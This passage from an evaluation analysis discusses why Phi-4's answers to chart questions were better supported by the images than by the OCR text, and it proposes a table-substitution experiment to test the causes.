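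A failed text search is the easiest cause to rule out. Phi-4 received the gold evidence mixed with distractors, so a failed search could not have left it out. This assumes the gold evidence for each question included the chart's text as well as its picture.

Difficulty reading the charts would lower the image score, so it cannot explain a gap in favour of images either. Such difficulty may well be present, though, since Phi-4 gave the correct short answer to only 11.2% of the filtered chart questions in Ji and Ng's main tests. An answer still earns the hit if it names the chart's subject correctly but misreads the value in question.

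The collection remains a strong candidate for the cause of the gap. A chart's OCR text or metadata can include the title and printed labels, but not the height of an unlabelled bar or the direction of a line. Only the picture would then support many true claims about the chart. The published totals do not show how often this happened, because finding out would require checking the text for each fact that the images supported.

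Phi-4 may also have favoured the charts, describing them and omitting facts from the text. When images and text conflicted in the earlier tests, the models did much better if the text was right, which makes a general preference for images less likely. However, those results did not include Phi-4, and the images and text in the chart questions did not conflict.

Replacing the OCR text with an accurate table of each chart's data would help explain the gap. If the gap closed, the original text had lacked the facts or garbled them. If it stayed open, the answers were describing things that only a picture shows, such as colours and shapes, or the judge was overlooking support in the table. A closed gap would still not show which source Phi-4 used. To find that out, the evaluator would have to edit a value in the table and see whether the answer changed.
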